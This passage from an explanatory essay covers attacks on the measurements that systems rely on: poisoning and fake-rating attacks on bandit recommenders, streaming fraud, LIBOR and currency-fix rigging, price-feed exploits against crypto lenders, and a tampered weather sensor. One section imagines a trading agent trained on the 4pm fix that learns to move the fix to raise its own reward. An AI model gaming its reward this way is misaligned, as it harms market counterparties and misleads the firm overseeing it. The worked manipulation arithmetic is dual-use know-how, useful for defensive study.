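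Liu and Shroff (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker does not need to know which algorithm the site uses. The total change their attack makes to the rewards grows only logarithmically over time. They also considered a site that collects clicks all day and updates its algorithm at night. An attacker who can edit the stored data before the update can calculate the smallest set of changes that will make the algorithm favor the target.

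In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) attacked algorithms built to cope with rewards that follow no fixed pattern, while keeping every reward within its normal range. Against a standard algorithm of this kind, the total change the attacker makes to the rewards is proportional to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so a hundredfold increase in rounds multiplies it by about 32. This total grows much faster than logarithmically, but the average change per round still shrinks toward zero. An algorithm that learns faster can be attacked with a smaller total change, because it abandons the options with lowered rewards sooner.

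### Adding fake ratings

Most outsiders cannot change a genuine customer's rating, but they can open accounts and submit false ratings. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only add records in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*. Each fake rating must be a valid value, such as one to five stars, but can be for any option, including one the system has not recommended lately.

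Suppose a restaurant with an average of 3.5 stars wants an app to recommend it ahead of a rival that has 200 genuine ratings averaging 4.5. The owner decides to pull the rival down to 3 stars, to leave some margin. The number of one-star ratings needed is

200 × (4.5 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 150.

The owner could instead submit five-star ratings for his own restaurant. He would need two for every genuine rating just to match an average of 4.5, and genuine ratings would keep arriving as the app sent more customers. After 10,000 genuine ratings, he would have needed 20,000 fake ones. So lowering the alternatives still takes fewer fake ratings than raising the target, even when the attacker cannot alter other people's ratings.

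The rival's average stays low because the app stops recommending it, so few new customers come and leave ratings that would raise it. Under UCB, the time before the algorithm tries a suppressed option again grows exponentially with the number of ratings that option already has, because its bonus grows only with the logarithm of time. In practice, people also find restaurants through friends or a search and then rate them, which would weaken the attack. The attack also requires many fake ratings when the owner's restaurant is itself rated near the bottom of the scale. If it averaged 1.5 stars and he had to pull the rival down to 1.25, he would need 2,600 fake ratings.

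Zeng and colleagues proved that the attack can work even if fake records, as a share of all rounds, approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also designed a second version for an attacker who can add only small batches of records at a time. Both results extend beyond UCB to other common algorithms. In their experiments on synthetic and real-world datasets, a small number of fake records could strongly bias the algorithms' choices. These experiments do not show whether a running service would catch the fake accounts.

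An attacker who can only raise rewards is in a much weaker position. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) cites a 2020 proof by Feng and colleagues that UCB, ε-greedy and a third common algorithm, Thompson sampling, are robust to such an attacker. An attacker can still lower rewards on a service that records likes but no dislikes if the service learns from the share of viewers who like something, because a fake viewer can reduce that share by watching without pressing the button.

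### Detecting the changes

Wang and colleagues also found a simple way to detect most known attacks of this kind. After every reward, the algorithm calculates a range of plausible values for each option's true average reward. If the ranges for one option at two times do not overlap, something has probably changed the rewards. The user sets the chance of a false alarm, for example at 5 percent.

This test would catch the attack on article A as soon as the first reward is changed, because the plausible ranges before and after the change do not overlap. After A's first genuine reward of about 0.6, the range runs from 0.29 to 0.91. After the first changed reward, A's average is about −0.22 and the range runs from −0.48 to 0.03.

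A more patient attacker could make smaller changes and keep the ranges overlapping. For UCB, Wang and colleagues proved that this approach fails if the better option's first reward exceeds the target's true average by more than a certain margin (0.31 in the example). The actual difference is 0.1, so a careful attacker could still succeed. The test therefore protects best where the options differ most, which is also where the attack would do the most harm per round. It assumes that the true averages stay fixed, so it would produce false alarms for a news article that loses its appeal after a day.

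### Algorithms that expect corruption

An algorithm can limit how much it relies on any small group of rewards, without trying to detect which ones are false. Some bandit algorithms keep a plausible range for each option's average reward and permanently drop an option when its range falls entirely below another's. A few false rewards early on can make such an algorithm drop the best option. In 2018 Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme proposed using wider ranges and running several copies of the algorithm at once. Some copies get only a small share of the rounds, so they learn slowly but get few of the false rewards, and their decisions can override those of the faster copies. In 2019 Gupta, Koren and Talwar improved on this with an algorithm that works in phases and avoids dropping a good option too early.

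These algorithms lose true reward roughly in proportion to the total corruption. Under this guarantee, an attacker can no longer cause a loss of 100,000 with changes that total 50, but one who can introduce more corruption can still cause a larger loss. If the changes add up to 50,000 over a million rounds, the guarantee allows a loss at least on the order of 50,000, which is half the loss from a complete takeover in the example.

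The guarantee also depends on when the attacker acts. It covers an attacker who must set the changes for every option before the algorithm chooses, and it counts the largest of those changes in each round, whether or not the algorithm picks that option. Lowering A by 0.2 in every round, in case the site shows it, would count as 200,000 over a million rounds. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees the choice first and adds to its total only when the site shows A. Liu and Shroff note that, because of this difference in timing, robust algorithms exist for the first attacker, but no algorithm that learns well can withstand the second.

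An attacker who makes option A look worse than option B can produce the same rewards that the agent would receive if A really were worse. An algorithm that would rightly settle on B when A is worse therefore also settles on B under the attack.

Some attacks do not reduce the site's reward. In Ma and Zhou's example, two products attract equally many clicks, and one seller wants the system to recommend his product every time. The site loses nothing if he succeeds, so a guarantee about lost reward does not protect the other seller.

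### Billions of fake plays

The prosecution of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, documents large-scale fake engagement. According to the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith used automated accounts from 2017 to 2024 to play songs he owned on services such as Spotify and Apple Music. In October 2017 he calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 plays a day and earn about $1.2 million a year at half a cent per play. By 2023 his accounts were producing as many as 80.9 million plays in a single month, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is about four times the rate he calculated in 2017.

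Streaming services generally set aside a share of their revenue for royalties and divide it among rights holders in proportion to their plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 200 million songs, so each play earns half a cent. If someone adds 20 million fake plays, those plays earn about $91,000, and each genuine play earns only about 0.45 cents. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that Smith's lawyers argued the scheme did not really affect any artists. Each artist may have lost little, but under this formula the artists' combined loss equals whatever the fake plays earn.

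Smith avoided attention by spreading the plays over many songs. He wrote to two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", and from 2018 he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. A check for sudden popularity in one song would have missed most of this. A check on each account had a better chance of catching it, because 636 songs a day on one account means a new song every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. A distributor warned Smith about suspicious plays in 2018, a streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019, and the organisation that collects songwriters' digital royalties stopped paying him in 2023. He denied everything each time.

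Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On October 6 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had sought nearly four years. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release (Cowen, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, 2026). Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). That is less than the $10 million or more that the indictment alleged.

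The case shows that a count can be accurate and still not measure what people use it to measure. The services correctly recorded that the songs had played, but the royalty system treated each play as a person listening. A fixed formula then turned the plays into money, so the fraud did not depend on a learning algorithm.

Smith's case is weak evidence about training, because the indictment does not allege that the fake plays changed any service's recommendations or that any service trained a recommender on them. His method was also nearly the opposite of the attacks on bandit algorithms, which concentrate a system's choices on one target. He needed each song to stay obscure, and he did not need the services to recommend his songs because his own accounts played them.

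## Financial benchmarks moved by the people who profit from them

Michael Smith had to fake billions of plays because each one earned only about half a cent. Slightly falsifying a financial benchmark, a published rate or price that people use to settle contracts, can be worth far more because the payments on many large contracts may depend on it.

*Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) illustrates the need for benchmarks with a contract on the future price of gold. When the contract settles, one side gains from a higher measured price and the other from a lower one, so they need a figure that neither controls. The temptation to cheat is especially strong if one side helps to produce the figure.

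The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other without collateral. In 2012, contracts worth well over $300 trillion depended on it. Many were interest rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed interest rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that follows LIBOR. Neither party hands over the sum itself, so traders can build very large positions.

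The gain from moving a benchmark is the size of the shift times the value of the contracts tied to it. For an annual interest rate, the result also has to be multiplied by the part of the year that the payment covers. Suppose a trader is due to receive one month's interest at LIBOR on $15 billion. If LIBOR comes out one basis point higher, which is 0.01 of a percentage point, the trader receives an extra

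0.0001 × $15 billion × 1/12 = $125,000.

The trader's counterparties lose the same amount.

### How a discarded figure moves the average

The British Bankers' Association, a trade association, ran LIBOR. Each business day it asked a panel of banks what rate they could have borrowed at just before 11 a.m. London time. The panels for the major currencies had 16 banks. Thomson Reuters dropped the four highest and four lowest of the 16 figures and averaged the remaining eight.

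This kind of average, called a trimmed mean, limits the effect of a false figure but does not remove it. Suppose the banks' honest estimates run from 4.01 to 4.16 percent in steps of 0.01. The middle eight run from 4.05 to 4.12 and average 4.085. Now the bank with the lowest estimate submits 5.00 instead of 4.01. Thomson Reuters discards the 5.00, but 4.05 is now among the four lowest figures and 4.13 is no longer among the four highest. The middle eight therefore run from 4.06 to 4.13, and the average rises by one basis point, to 4.095.

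| Banks that submit 5.00 | Figures in the average | Published rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 to 4.12 | 4.085% | – |
| The lowest one | 4.06 to 4.13 | 4.095% | 1 basis point |
| The lowest four | 4.09 to 4.16 | 4.125% | 4 basis points |
| The lowest five | 4.10 to 4.16, and one 5.00 | 4.239% | 15.4 basis points |

Up to four colluding banks gain nothing by submitting 50 percent instead of 5, because the calculation discards their figures either way. If a fifth bank joins, one false figure gets into the average, and the rate rises with that figure. A plain average of all 16 figures would give much less protection, since a single false submission of 5.00 percent would raise it by 6.2 basis points.

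Real requests were often much smaller. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) recounts one from November 2005. Matthew Connolly, who supervised traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed the colleague in London who submitted the bank's dollar rates. Connolly's traders were due to receive one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion, so he asked for a higher rate. The colleague had planned to submit about 4.29 percent but submitted 4.295. The other seven figures in the middle eight were all 4.29, so the published rate was 4.29063 instead of 4.29. If the whole $15 billion depended on that day's rate, the change earned the bank about $7,800. That is a small sum for Deutsche Bank, but the request took only an email, and there were many chances to repeat it because LIBOR was published every business day in ten currencies and for many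 lengths of loan.

A submission shifted by half a basis point was also hard to prove false, because the bank had usually not borrowed anything at the relevant moment and the submitter had to estimate a hypothetical rate. In the court's example, an honest submitter might be able to say only that the rate would have been between 2.50 and 2.53 percent.

### Low figures in a crisis and figures for traders

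Banks had two reasons to misreport their rates, and one was to avoid looking weak. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some banks claimed that they could borrow more cheaply than they really could, a practice known as lowballing. LIBOR's administrators published each bank's figure under its name, and a bank that admitted to paying more than its rivals would have looked close to failure. Publishing the names made the process more transparent but also encouraged banks to lie. One later proposal was to wait three months before publishing each bank's figure.

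Traders like Connolly based their requests on which contracts were due, not on how healthy a bank looked, so a trader might want LIBOR high one day and low the next. Duffie and Stein reproduce another message from November 2005 in which a Barclays trader wanted a low one-month rate and a high three-month rate for the same day.

Lowballing was easier to detect because it always pushed the figures down. The banks' figures were suspiciously close together, and researchers later found that LIBOR had stayed well below banks' actual borrowing costs. That comparison could easily miss the changes traders requested. If a bank submits half a basis point too much on some days and half a basis point too little on others, its errors can average out to zero over a year even though each one makes the bank money. Much of the evidence for these requests came from the traders' emails and chat messages.

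### Real trades at four o'clock

Traders also manipulated the WM/Reuters 4pm fix, the main benchmark for exchange rates, even though it was based on actual trades rather than banks' opinions. Until 2015, its software sampled trades for one minute around 4 p.m. London time, taking one trade per second from each trading platform it used. It calculated the median price of trades made at buyers' quoted prices and the median price of trades made at sellers' quoted prices, then published the midpoint between the two.

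Clients often ask a bank to trade for them at the fix before anyone knows what it will be. If they are selling pounds, the bank agrees to buy the pounds at the fix and sells them in the market at about the same time. It profits if the fix is lower than the average price at which it sold, and its own selling tends to push the price down.

According to the *Final Notice* (2014) that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority issued to HSBC, traders at HSBC and three other firms spent most of an hour before one fix of the pound-dollar rate telling each other in chat rooms how many pounds their clients were selling. One of them traded in advance with a large buyer so that the buyer's purchases would not hold the price up during the window. HSBC sold about £70 million before the window opened, while the pound fell from $1.6044 to $1.6009. In the first five seconds of the window, it offered another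 £101 million, and buyers' best price fell to $1.6000. HSBC accounted for 51 percent of the pounds sold for dollars on the Reuters platform during the one-minute window. The fix was $1.6003, and HSBC made about $162,000.

That profit was about 0.04 cents per pound on the £381 million HSBC sold, and it does not show how far HSBC moved the fix. Its clients wanted to sell, so the pound might have fallen anyway. HSBC had told another trader that it had £400 million to sell for clients, so its total sales were about what ordinary hedging would have required. Without the chat messages, it would have been much harder to distinguish this trading from ordinary hedging of client orders.

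Basing the currency fix on transactions made manipulation more expensive. A LIBOR submitter could change a figure for free, while a currency trader had to find counterparties and might have to sell at a poor price. But the bank still had a conflict of interest, because it had to trade near the fix to serve its clients and made money if its trading moved the rate. A false LIBOR submission misreported a bank's borrowing costs without changing them, whereas HSBC's selling at the fix influenced the prices themselves, which the software then recorded correctly.

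In February 2015, the fix's administrator extended the window from one minute to five. Evans, O'Neill and colleagues tested the change in *Fixing the Fix?* (2018) by adding trades at distorted prices to simulated data. The longer window halved the effect of these trades, which was below one basis point with either window. The test is little guide to what HSBC did, because a median mostly ignores a few odd trades, while HSBC's selling came with a fall of almost six basis points in the price available to everyone. A longer window probably helps against that kind of selling too, since a manipulator has to keep up the pressure for five minutes.

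The longer window made it harder for honest investors to get the benchmark price by trading during the window. For the largest currencies in the study, they missed it by two to five times as much as before. Research by Muhle-Karbe and Oomen, reported in The Full FX's *FX Fixes*, found that a window that is too short costs clients too much, while one that is too long makes it uneconomic for a bank to guarantee them the benchmark price.

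### Fines and quashed convictions

In November 2014, five banks agreed to pay almost $3.4 billion over the currency benchmarks. Fortune (2014) reported that some of them had kept manipulating the currency market while under investigation over LIBOR. That month the FCA also fined HSBC £216 million for failing to control its London currency traders. The fine covered more than five years, so it should not be compared with the profit from a single afternoon.

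The following May, Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland agreed to plead guilty to crimes in the currency market and pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal fines (Justice Department, *Five Major Banks Agree to Parent-Level Guilty Pleas*). UBS agreed to plead guilty to manipulating LIBOR and pay $203 million, because it had broken an earlier agreement that spared it prosecution (Justice Department, *FX Spot Market Manipulation Press Conference*). Together with the November settlements, this brought the penalties to nearly $9 billion (The Christian Science Monitor, *Five banks to pay almost $6 billion in fines for rate rigging*).

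Prosecutors had less success against individuals. Between 2013 and 2019, Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and its euro counterpart, EURIBOR. Seven were convicted at trial, two pleaded guilty and 11 were acquitted. Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives at UBS and then Citigroup, was sentenced in 2015 to 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, was sentenced to four years in 2019.

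On July 23, 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Palombo because the trial judges had misdirected the juries. At Hayes's trial, the judge told the jury that if a submitter took any account of the bank's trading interests, the rate was, as a matter of law, not a genuine or honest answer. The Supreme Court held that a submission is honest if the submitter really holds the opinion it expresses, which is a question of fact that the jury should have decided. Hayes had admitted asking for figures that suited his trades but said he wanted them only from within the range of reasonable estimates. The judge's direction prevented the jury from considering that defence. The judge at Palombo's trial made a less serious version of the same error.

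The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man. It did not find that the two men were innocent or that such requests were acceptable. The Serious Fraud Office decided not to seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) that five more convictions may be unsafe.

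An American appeals court had already reversed Connolly's conviction in 2022 for a different reason, holding that prosecutors had to show that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rate it submitted. The UK Supreme Court pointed out that, taken literally, this test would make it impossible to prove that an inflated rate was false, because a bank can always borrow at more than the market rate. The test in English law is what the submitter believed, which can be proved, but only with evidence about that person's state of mind. Since the events in these cases, Parliament has made it a specific offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement when a benchmark is being set.

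### When manipulation pays

Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, looked for a benchmark formula that would resist manipulation even if every trader were willing to cheat. They mention that oil traders are said to sell a little oil at a loss to lower the published price and then buy shiploads at that price.

Suppose a trader sells 1,000 barrels at $1 below the market price, which costs him $1,000, and plans to buy a million barrels at the benchmark price. The benchmark is calculated from his sale and nine others of 100,000 barrels each. If it is a simple average of the ten prices, it falls by 10 cents and he saves $100,000. If it weights each price by the number of barrels sold, it falls by only about 0.11 cents and he saves about $1,110, barely more than the $1,000 he lost on the sale.

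With volume weighting, there is a simple rule for when this pays. Let V be the total volume of trades in the benchmark and R the size of the trader's position that depends on it. If he makes a trade of size *s* at a price that is wrong by *z*, then

cost = *s* × *z*

gain = R × *z* × *s*/V.

Manipulation gains a trader more than it costs whenever the trader's position, R, is larger than V, the total volume of trades behind the benchmark, whatever the values of *s* and *z*. Fines and the risk of being caught raise the cost, so the trader needs a larger position to profit. Basing LIBOR on actual interbank loans would therefore not have been enough, because there were very few such loans at the most widely used lengths of three and six months, and hundreds of trillions of dollars in contracts depended on the rate.

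In Duffie and Dworczak's model, which allows any weighting by trade size, a robust benchmark gives almost no weight to small trades because they are cheap to fake. The weight rises with trade size but levels off for large trades, so that the traders with the most to gain cannot keep increasing their influence by making larger trades.

The most accurate benchmark may allow some manipulation. In one of their examples, ten traders each make one trade, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest position any of them can hold is 5. If nobody had a reason to cheat, it would be best to weight all ten trades equally, which gives a mean squared error (the average squared gap between the benchmark and the true value) of 0.10. The administrator can deter all manipulation by making each weight proportional to the trade's size, but this gives little weight to the honest information in small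 trades, and the error rises to 0.167. The best compromise stops increasing the weight at size 0.5. On average, one trader in five then manipulates, but the error is slightly lower, at 0.160.

If traders can secretly split a large trade into small ones, a formula in which a trade's weight levels off as trades get larger gives them a reason to do so. The best linear formula is then the ordinary volume-weighted average, which splitting does not affect. Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, also identify the only linear formula that withstands a certain form of collusion.

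The theory covers formulas that add up weighted prices, but not medians or trimmed means, so it cannot show whether LIBOR's trimming was a good choice. The basic model also assumes that a manipulator distorts only the price of his own trade, but HSBC's selling could affect the prices of other people's trades.

An administrator can also make V larger by collecting data over a longer window or from related kinds of trade. Duffie and Stein recommend this but note that the added trades may measure something slightly different. They proposed calculating LIBOR from banks' borrowing from all kinds of lenders, not only other banks. That would have been harder to manipulate but further from LIBOR's original definition.

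### From LIBOR to SOFR

Regulators eventually chose a different quantity to measure. In the United States, the main replacement for LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes each business day. It measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight with US Treasury securities as collateral. By 2024, LIBOR was no longer in use.

SOFR is a volume-weighted median of actual transactions, according to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data*. The bank orders the loans from the lowest rate to the highest and takes the rate at the middle dollar. Suppose lenders provide $45 billion at 4.28 percent, $10 billion at 4.30 percent and $45 billion at 4.33 percent. The middle dollar is lent at 4.30 percent, so that is the result. One extra loan of $1 million at 10 percent would not change the result. To raise it to 4.33 percent,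 a manipulator would have to add more than $10 billion of loans at that rate or higher.

Even when a benchmark uses real transactions, its administrator has to decide which ones count. Some lenders accept an unusually low rate to obtain a particular Treasury security, so the rate on these "specials" is a poor measure of the general cost of borrowing. The New York Fed used to remove a share of low-rate trades that varied from day to day and sometimes fell to 7 percent of one part of the market. Its *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Modifications* suggested always removing the lowest 20 percent there, to balance the risk of keeping specials against the risk of discarding good data. The New York Fed adopted this change in November 2024 and also began excluding trades between affiliated firms. It publishes the volume of trades alongside each rate, so users can see when the market is thin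 (New York Fed, 2026).

LIBOR included the extra interest that lenders charge because a bank might fail, and SOFR leaves most of that out. SOFR is therefore less useful to a bank that wants to protect itself against a rise in its own borrowing costs. But Duffie and Stein argued that many traders only wanted a measure of general interest rates and used LIBOR because everyone else did. SOFR may suit those traders better.

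### A trading agent rewarded at the fix

LIBOR differs from most of the AI systems described so far because the panel banks being measured submitted the measurements themselves. Robin does not label its own picks, and an advertising agent does not report its own sales. A language model rewarded according to its own assessment of its work would be closer to the banks' position.

Another difference is that traders wanted LIBOR high on some days and low on others, while a learning agent always gains from a higher reward. The measurement errors it can exploit therefore tend to push the reward in one direction, as lowballing did with LIBOR, so engineers have a better chance of finding them by comparing average rewards with a second measurement.

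The currency fix is a closer comparison. Suppose a firm trains an agent to trade pounds and rewards it based on the value of its holdings at the 4pm fix. If the agent happens to buy heavily during the window and this raises the fix, its existing holdings gain value. When that gain exceeds the cost of the extra trades, training makes such trades more likely. The agent doesn't need a chat room to do this, so investigators would find no messages like the ones that exposed the currency traders. The firm could instead value the holdings at an average price from the next day, when the effect of the agent's buying may have faded. But a day of unrelated news would also affect that price, and the noisier reward would slow the agent's learning.

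## Automated contracts and bets that settle on a single feed

A bank that moved LIBOR by one basis point gained one basis point of interest on its contracts. But a false price can cost an automated lending contract everything it holds, because its borrowers are anonymous and cannot be pursued if they disappear.

### A loan against a reported price

The blockchain lending contracts introduced in the first section pool deposits from many users and lend them to people who put up another token as collateral. The contract values the collateral by multiplying the number of tokens by the price from its feed, then lends up to a fixed share of that value, say 75 percent. If the borrower never repays, the contract can recover only the collateral.

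Suppose a token is worth $1 and someone deposits a million of them. The contract will lend $750,000, so a borrower who walks away loses $250,000. If the feed wrongly reports a price of $10, the contract will lend $7.5 million, and the borrower gains $6.5 million by walking away.

More generally, let N be the number of tokens deposited, *p* their true price, P the reported price and *c* the share that the contract lends. Let L be the amount available to lend and K the cost of making the feed report P. Then

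attacker's profit = (the smaller of *c*NP and L) − N*p* − K.

An attack is profitable when the loan is worth more than the abandoned collateral plus the cost of moving the reading. The lending limit gives some protection, since at a limit of 75 percent the feed has to overstate the price by more than a third before an attacker gains by walking away. Otherwise, the danger depends mostly on the size of the loan, L, and the cost of moving the reading, K. These are largely unrelated, because L depends on how much other people have deposited and K on how thinly the collateral trades. A pool holding $100 million is at risk if it accepts even one obscure token without a cap and a few thousand dollars can move that token's price.

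### Two accounts at Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform with its own token, MNGO. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts there with about $5 million in each. One account then sold the other nearly half a billion MNGO perpetuals at about 4 cents each. A perpetual is a futures contract with no expiry date. Its buyer gains when the token's price rises, and its seller loses the same amount. The two accounts' gains and losses therefore cancelled out, but Mango treated them as separate customers.

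Mango's price feed drew on three outside exchanges. Eisenberg bought MNGO heavily on all three, and because the token was thinly traded, its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Each rise of 10 cents added nearly $50 million to the buying account and took the same amount from the selling account. Mango accepted the gain as collateral, and the buying account borrowed about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies. The selling account owed far more than the $5 million in it, and Mango had no way to collect the rest. When Eisenberg stopped buying, the price collapsed. He later returned about $67 million under a deal that MNGO holders voted to approve.

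The feed correctly reported real trades throughout. Eisenberg changed the price itself, as the currency traders did when they sold pounds around the 4pm fix.

In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud, the Justice Department announced. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict, giving one reason for the two commodities charges and another for the wire fraud charge.

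The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had not established venue, which requires them to try a case in a district connected to the crime. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and that the government had not sufficiently linked his trading to New York. That finding does not settle whether the trading was illegal manipulation, and a failure of venue does not normally prevent a new trial in the right district.

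The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement. They had argued that by pressing the "borrow" button he represented his collateral as valuable. But the judge wrote that the platform itself measured the collateral, "so he didn't represent anything untrue", in a passage quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The trial also produced no evidence that Mango, which had no terms of service, required borrowers to promise repayment. Unlike someone who overstates the value of a house to a loan officer, a borrower makes no claim about the collateral's value when the contract reads it from its own feed.

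According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), Mango's code could help define what was deceptive on Mango, but the court did not treat it as relevant to the purchases on the outside exchanges, which it judged by their effect on the broader market. The ruling is therefore narrower than the reading people sometimes give it, that whatever the code permits is legal.

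Prosecutors have appealed Eisenberg's wire fraud acquittal. In a brief filed on December 22, 2025, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intent to repay, and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep their accounts solvent. They also compared Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, because people could change or pause it and did so after the attack.

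### One trade and one missing multiplication

YieldBlox, a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain, lost about $10.2 million in February 2026 to a cheaper version of the same attack. Its feed reported a volume-weighted average price, which a small trade barely affects when other people are trading. But the collateral token traded so rarely that an attacker could make the only trade in the period, and that trade would set the average whatever its size. A trade at roughly a hundred times the normal price set the reading, and the attacker borrowed against the token at that inflated value.

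By the previous section's rule, manipulation is profitable when a trader's position exceeds the volume of trades used to calculate the benchmark. At YieldBlox, that volume could be a single trade by the attacker. A feed can guard against this by reporting no price when trading falls below a minimum, but the contract must then stop lending or use an old price.

The same month, a configuration error caused another lending service, Moonwell, to price a token called cbETH at about a dollar instead of about $2,200. Each token represents ether held by the company Coinbase and was worth about 1.1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The software should have multiplied that ratio by the price of ether in dollars. It received an accurate ratio, but the new configuration left out the multiplication, so it treated 1.1 ether as $1.10.

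A price that is too low hurts existing borrowers. When a loan appears to exceed the value of its collateral, a lending contract lets anyone repay some of the debt and take collateral of the same reported value, plus a small bonus. Automated traders could therefore repay about a dollar of debt and collect a token worth $2,200. This left the rest of the loans without collateral and Moonwell with about $1.8 million in bad debt.

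In the attack condition, K was zero because nobody had to move the price. A rule rejecting any price that drops by 99.9 percent in one step would have caught this error. The threshold for such a rule is hard to set, because cryptocurrencies sometimes lose most of their value in a day, and a contract that rejects a genuine crash keeps lending against worthless collateral.

### A thermometer at a Paris airport

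Contracts can also settle on readings from physical instruments. On the prediction market Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 5 cents implies a probability of about 5 percent. Some of these contracts covered the day's highest temperature in Paris. They reportedly depended on a single sensor that the French weather service, Météo-France, operates near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport (Euronews, 2026).

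On April 6, 2026, the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes, although other sources showed different figures. It jumped again, by 5°C, on April 15. Both jumps came in the evening and produced the site's highest recorded temperature that day, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), which drew on the station's data. Euronews dates the second jump to April 19, probably by mistake, since DL News also gives April 15.

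A daily high is easy to falsify because one brief reading can set it, and no other reading that day can lower it. Falsifying it in the evening is also profitable, because the real temperature is usually falling by then, so a bet on a new high costs almost nothing.

Reports of the winnings differ. MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging* describes one account that made $13,990 on a stake of less than $30, at implied odds of 0.2 percent, and another that turned $119 into more than $21,000. Euronews reports that a single user won almost €30,000 on April 6 alone. The two accounts' winnings add up to about $35,000, or about €30,000 at $1.17 to the euro, so the Euronews figure may combine both accounts and both days. Either way, the stakes were tiny, and the attack condition would have held for anyone who could reach the sensor without being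 caught.

Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging interference with an automated data system. It told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. Physical findings are better evidence than unusual readings, but the agency declined to say what they were. The popular story that someone used a hair dryer is unverified. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentions a lighter and a lucky coincidence as other possibilities. Winning bets at very long odds are suspicious, particularly on the two days in question, but many people make such bets and a few win honestly.

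The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), published by the French gambling regulator ANJ. In July, ANJ still said only that the sensors "may have been hacked". The public evidence therefore supports a suspicion of tampering but does not establish who did it or how. ANJ also noted that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users, which makes it harder to link an account to someone who may have tampered with a sensor. On July 16, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on the ground that the site promoted illegal gambling.

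Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a different weather station, so they no longer depend on the suspect instrument. But if one thermometer still decides the result, the contracts' security depends on how well that thermometer is physically protected. The airport also uses the original sensor's readings to operate safely, so their accuracy matters to people who never placed a bet.

### Ten seconds before the close

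Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at or above its price at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines whether traders holding these contracts bought or sold Bitcoin just before the close to change the result.

The contract's price feed, from a company called Chainlink, combines prices from many exchanges and takes the median at two stages of the calculation. A push on the largest exchange, Binance, can still carry over into the combined price, because other traders profit from any gap between exchanges and so keep the exchanges' prices within a few hundredths of a percent of each other.

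A manipulator also doesn't have to move the price far. In a typical five-minute period, Bitcoin's price ended only 0.066 percent from where it began. The market for the contracts is small, with about 105,000 changing hands in the median period, while people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. A manipulator only has to move the price past the threshold in the last few seconds, which doesn't require matching all that trading.

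Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before and after the contract launched on February 12, 2026. The imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds of each period, relative to the rest of the period, was 50 percent larger than before any of these contracts existed. In about 6 percent of periods, the outcome was still undecided ten seconds before the end, with the contract priced between 40 and 60 cents. The final imbalance in these periods was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth elsewhere. A price change caused by news about Bitcoin would last longer.

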